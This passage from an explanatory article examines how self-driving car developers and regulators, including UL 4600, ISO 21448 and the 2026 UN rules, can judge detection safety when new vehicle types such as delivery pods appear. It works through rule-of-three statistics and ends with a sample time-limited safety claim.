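Koopman and Widen explain that UL 4600 allows for considerable uncertainty at release. It requires companies to track Safety Performance Indicators and use what they learn on the road to improve the system. One such indicator could count objects labelled "pedestrian" that move faster than a person can run. If a company assumes fewer than one per 10,000 kilometres in its safety case and the fleet records ten, it knows the assumption has failed. But UL 4600 lets whoever writes the safety case define what counts as safe, so a company can follow the standard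 without promising any particular detection rate.

### Does "safety" need a new definition?

Koopman and Widen think the definitions in all these standards need rewriting. ISO 21448 allows for improvements after release, but still relies on developers being able to reduce the risk to a reasonable level beforehand. That may be impossible if the hazards are heavy-tailed, meaning there are a great many kinds, each very rare.

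If there are 1,000 kinds of strange vehicle and a self-driving car meets each kind once in a billion miles, it will meet a strange vehicle of some kind about once every million miles. In a test of 10 million miles, the developer will discover about 10 of the 1,000 kinds. Fixing the car's handling of all 10 will cover only 1 per cent of its encounters with strange vehicles, and manufacturers may have added another 10 kinds in the meantime.

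Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. These would usually include a limit on overall risk, but others could be legal or ethical, such as a limit on harm to a particular group. Their definition of a safety case drops the reference to a given environment, and their definition of safety engineering covers the system's whole life. They argue that a car has to remain acceptably safe in whatever environment it meets, if necessary by detecting that it has exceeded its limits and reducing the risk.

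The new definition doesn't supply new evidence, and it may demand more than any developer can provide. No test covers every possible environment, so a strict regulator could reject every safety case, while a lenient one could accept a vague promise to keep monitoring. The proposal works better as a rule about what a safety case must contain. If the case has to cover the system's whole life, the developer must explain who will notice a new kind of vehicle and what they will do about it. Koopman and Widen present their definitions as the start of a discussion, so they may well expect such objections.

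### What do regulators require in December 2026?

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The forum adopted the same rules under two international agreements, according to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement.

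The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to member countries on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The version under the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should start the process of adopting some or all of such a regulation into its own law, or give a written reason if it can't.

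GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that summarises regulatory documents, describes the main requirements. Manufacturers have to test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. They also have to write a safety case and monitor the vehicles after release.

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, reports that a car must avoid "safety-relevant objects". This wording is better than a list of vehicle classes, because a pod is relevant to safety whether or not anyone has classified it. Regulators will also audit whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Manufacturers can foresee that new vehicles will appear, even if they can't foresee the exact shape of next year's pod, so they would have a weak excuse for not preparing.

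The regulation may need further work before authorities can check all this consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK reported in September 2026 that some requirements have no instructions for assessing them. In October, Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because their decisions are hard to inspect. If such a system doesn't output a list of objects, an authority can't count the vehicles the system missed.

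Manufacturers will have to monitor and report on performance continuously, but they may not have to report every misread vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal to count systematic or repeated departures from the driving requirements as reportable failures. A car that labels every pod "car" but has so far passed them all safely may not have departed from any requirement.

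Regulators also have to choose indicators that reveal such errors. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research based on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, which tested how well two measurements separate crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But a car that calculates either measurement from its own object list will get no warning about a pod it hasn't detected.

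The rules on updates are still under discussion. In May 2026, a list of remaining work included "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the Netherlands proposed supervising how manufacturers manage their AI, including its data, testing and updates, so that authorities wouldn't have to re-approve each new model. Such supervision would help a manufacturer add a class for pods quickly. But an update introduced the fault behind Cruise's bus collision, so authorities would still have good reason to require tests on familiar vehicles.

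The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes and in car parks. It lists false and missed detections as hazards that can arise without a fault, and requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. It defines an identification number for the software that matters for approval, which helps authorities tell versions apart. These provisions come from the original text, and the current amended version dates from 24 March 2026.

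In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so an update doesn't need federal approval. NHTSA can investigate a defect and require a safety recall. The agency is revising its voluntary guidance, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety cases and monitoring after release among the possible topics. The comment period runs until at least 31 July 2027.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform, but leaves many technical details to later regulations.

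### How much can a test prove?

A safety case also needs statistics, and the easiest result to analyse is a test with no failures. If a detector misses a share *p* of vehicles, its chance of finding all the vehicles in *n* independent encounters is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is high, a perfect result is very unlikely. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, statisticians set this expression equal to 0.05. For large *n*, the solution is approximately

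*p* = 3/*n*

A developer whose detector finds all 3,000 vehicles in a test can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. This calculation, called the rule of three, divides 3 by the number of vehicles in the test. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 in a million therefore takes 3 million encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one vehicle, the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two misses it becomes 6.3.

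The rule assumes that conditions stay the same and that the encounters are independent, but frames of the same vehicle are not independent. If a kind of vehicle doesn't appear in the test, *n* is zero, so the test sets no upper limit on how often the detector will miss it.

### Ten times as many misses with the same software

Consider an invented detector that misses 1 in 1,000,000 familiar vehicles and 1 in 1,000 vehicles of a new kind. If the new kind makes up a share *s* of encounters, the overall miss rate is

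(1 − *s*) × 0.000001 + *s* × 0.001

| New kind's share of encounters | Misses per million encounters | Share of misses that involve the new kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1% | 11.0 | 91% |

As the new kind's share grows from 0.01 to 1 per cent, the overall miss rate rises tenfold, although nobody has changed the software.

Suppose the developer tested the detector on 10 million encounters when the new kind made up 0.01 per cent of them. The expected result is 11 misses. With that result, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the overall rate is below 1.8 misses per million encounters. This is correct for the traffic in the test, but once the new kind reaches 1 per cent of encounters, the real rate is six times that limit.

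The developer could have noticed the problem earlier by scoring the new kind of vehicle separately, provided the annotators had a label for it. The test would contain about 1,000 encounters with the new kind and, on average, one miss, so the miss rate would be a thousand times the rate for familiar vehicles. But there is a 37 per cent chance that the test would contain no such miss.

A developer doesn't know how often its detector will miss a kind of vehicle that doesn't exist yet. If the detector misses 1 in a million existing vehicles but every vehicle of the new kind, its overall miss rate doubles once the new kind makes up 1 in a million encounters. A fleet of 3,067 cars that each pass 1,000 vehicles a day would then meet about three of the new vehicles a day. A developer who assumes the worst therefore can't promise a low miss rate for long.

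Developers could estimate how often a detector will miss new kinds of vehicles by leaving several existing kinds, such as street sweepers and cargo tricycles, out of the training data and then testing the detector on them. The result isn't a guarantee, because the next new vehicle may be stranger than any of these, but it is a better estimate than assuming that the detector will miss every unfamiliar vehicle or none.

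### Would crash statistics be enough?

Someone could argue that detection rates don't matter as long as the cars rarely crash. Crash statistics have the important advantage of including harm from causes that nobody predicted. They also leave out errors that make no difference, such as labelling a street sweeper "truck". If a fleet's crash rate stayed low for years while the vehicles around it changed, that would be good evidence that its developer was keeping up with the changes.

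Evidence from a fleet's crash record takes a long time to collect. A fleet must drive 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is involved in fewer than one death per 100 million miles, which is slightly better than the average on American roads. Waymo, which has one of the longest records, announced in 2026 that it had passed 200 million miles. By the time a fleet has driven far enough, its software and the traffic around it will have changed. Minor crashes are more common, so a company can learn from them sooner.

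An overall crash rate can also hide harm to one group. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. Something similar could happen to people who ride in pods. Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes a year on roads where human drivers would have had 200. If 20 of the fleet's crashes involve pods and human drivers would have had 2, the fleet is ten times as dangerous to people in pods as human drivers would be, even though it has half as many injury crashes overall.

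### How much does a backup layer help?

A car that also detects occupied space without classifying it may avoid a pod that its detector misses. Suppose this second layer catches 99 per cent of the vehicles the detector misses, whether familiar or new. In the invented example, with the new kind at 1 per cent of encounters, the rate of vehicles missed by both layers would be 0.11 per million, compared with 11 for the detector alone.

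This is a large improvement, but the rate has still risen tenfold from the 0.011 per million it was when the new kind's share was 0.01 per cent. The backup makes the car much safer but does not reduce the relative effect of a change in traffic on its miss rate.

The benefit also depends on how well the second layer detects the new kind of vehicle. If it detects only half of the missed pods, perhaps because they reflect little laser light, the combined miss rate at 1 per cent is about 5 per million. A safety case should therefore rely on a backup only as far as the developer has tested it on unfamiliar vehicles.

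### Human drivers meet new vehicles too

Human drivers regularly encounter vehicles they have never seen before and usually cope, and nobody expects them to prove beforehand that they will recognise each one. Someone who has never seen a delivery pod can tell that it has wheels and a driver, and can slow down if its movements seem odd.

Regulators use human drivers as a benchmark. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN regulation requires automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD).

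A relative standard has an advantage when vehicles change, because human drivers face the same new traffic. If pods are hard for everyone to predict, human drivers will crash more often too, so a self-driving car can remain as safe as they are without being perfect.

The result depends on which human drivers the manufacturer chooses for comparison. An average of all drivers includes people who are drunk or half asleep. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, proposed guidance on the UN benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver" allows manufacturers to use a reference driver, a standard of behaviour or a combination of methods. Under the guidance, they should explain their choice and take national differences into account.

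The comparison also has to include encounters with new vehicles. A fleet may do better than human drivers in ordinary traffic, because fatigue doesn't affect it, but worse around pods. If regulators look only at the total, the good results can outweigh the bad. To compare encounters with pods directly, they would need to know how often human drivers misjudge unfamiliar vehicles, and crash reports rarely record this.

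A human driver who misjudges a pod will probably be more careful around the next one, but a self-driving fleet can repeat its mistake, as Waymo's did with the towed pickup, until the developer intervenes.

### A claim with a date and a deadline

A developer can state how well its system worked on a given date and how the company will respond when traffic changes, but it can't honestly claim that the system will detect every future vehicle. The limits of its claims should follow from the test results.

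In the invented example, suppose the company wants to keep the overall rate below 3 misses per million encounters. Its test supports a limit of 1.8, which leaves 1.2 for vehicles the test did not include. If the detector misses 1 in 1,000 of those vehicles, they will use up this margin when they make up 0.12 per cent of encounters. The company could therefore start a review at 0.05 per cent, to leave time to act.

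To measure the share of vehicles that are of a new kind, people have to check raw recordings, because the detector's object list leaves out any vehicle it missed. If they check 6,000 randomly chosen vehicles and find none of a new kind, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that the share is below 0.05 per cent. At ten seconds per vehicle, the check takes about 17 hours. But a courier company can put 200 delivery pods on the road in a day, so some events, such as a launch of that kind, should start a review immediately.

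The response also needs a deadline. If a fleet meets 3 million vehicles a day and 1 per cent are pods, it would miss about 30 pods and 3 familiar vehicles a day. Most misses won't lead to a crash, but the fleet would miss about 900 pods during a month's delay. The company may need weeks to retrain the detector, but it can remove a street from the operating area much sooner.

With these numbers, the company could replace "The system detects all vehicles in its operating area" with the claim below. The company would need similar claims for size, class and predicted movement.

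> On 1 December 2026, software version 8.2 missed fewer than 2 in a million vehicles within 60 metres, at 95 per cent confidence. This applies to the vehicle kinds listed in the appendix, on the mapped city streets, at speeds up to 50 kilometres an hour, in traffic recorded from June to November 2026. In separate tests, the system missed about 1 in 1,000 vehicles of kinds we had left out of its training data. Each week, we check 6,000 randomly chosen vehicles in raw recordings. We will review this claim if we find an unlisted kind, an operator announces one, a traffic rule changes, or one of our cars hits or nearly hits an unlisted vehicle. Within two days, we will either show by testing that the system can handle the change or stop driving on the affected streets. This claim expires on 1 June 2027 unless we repeat the tests on new recordings.
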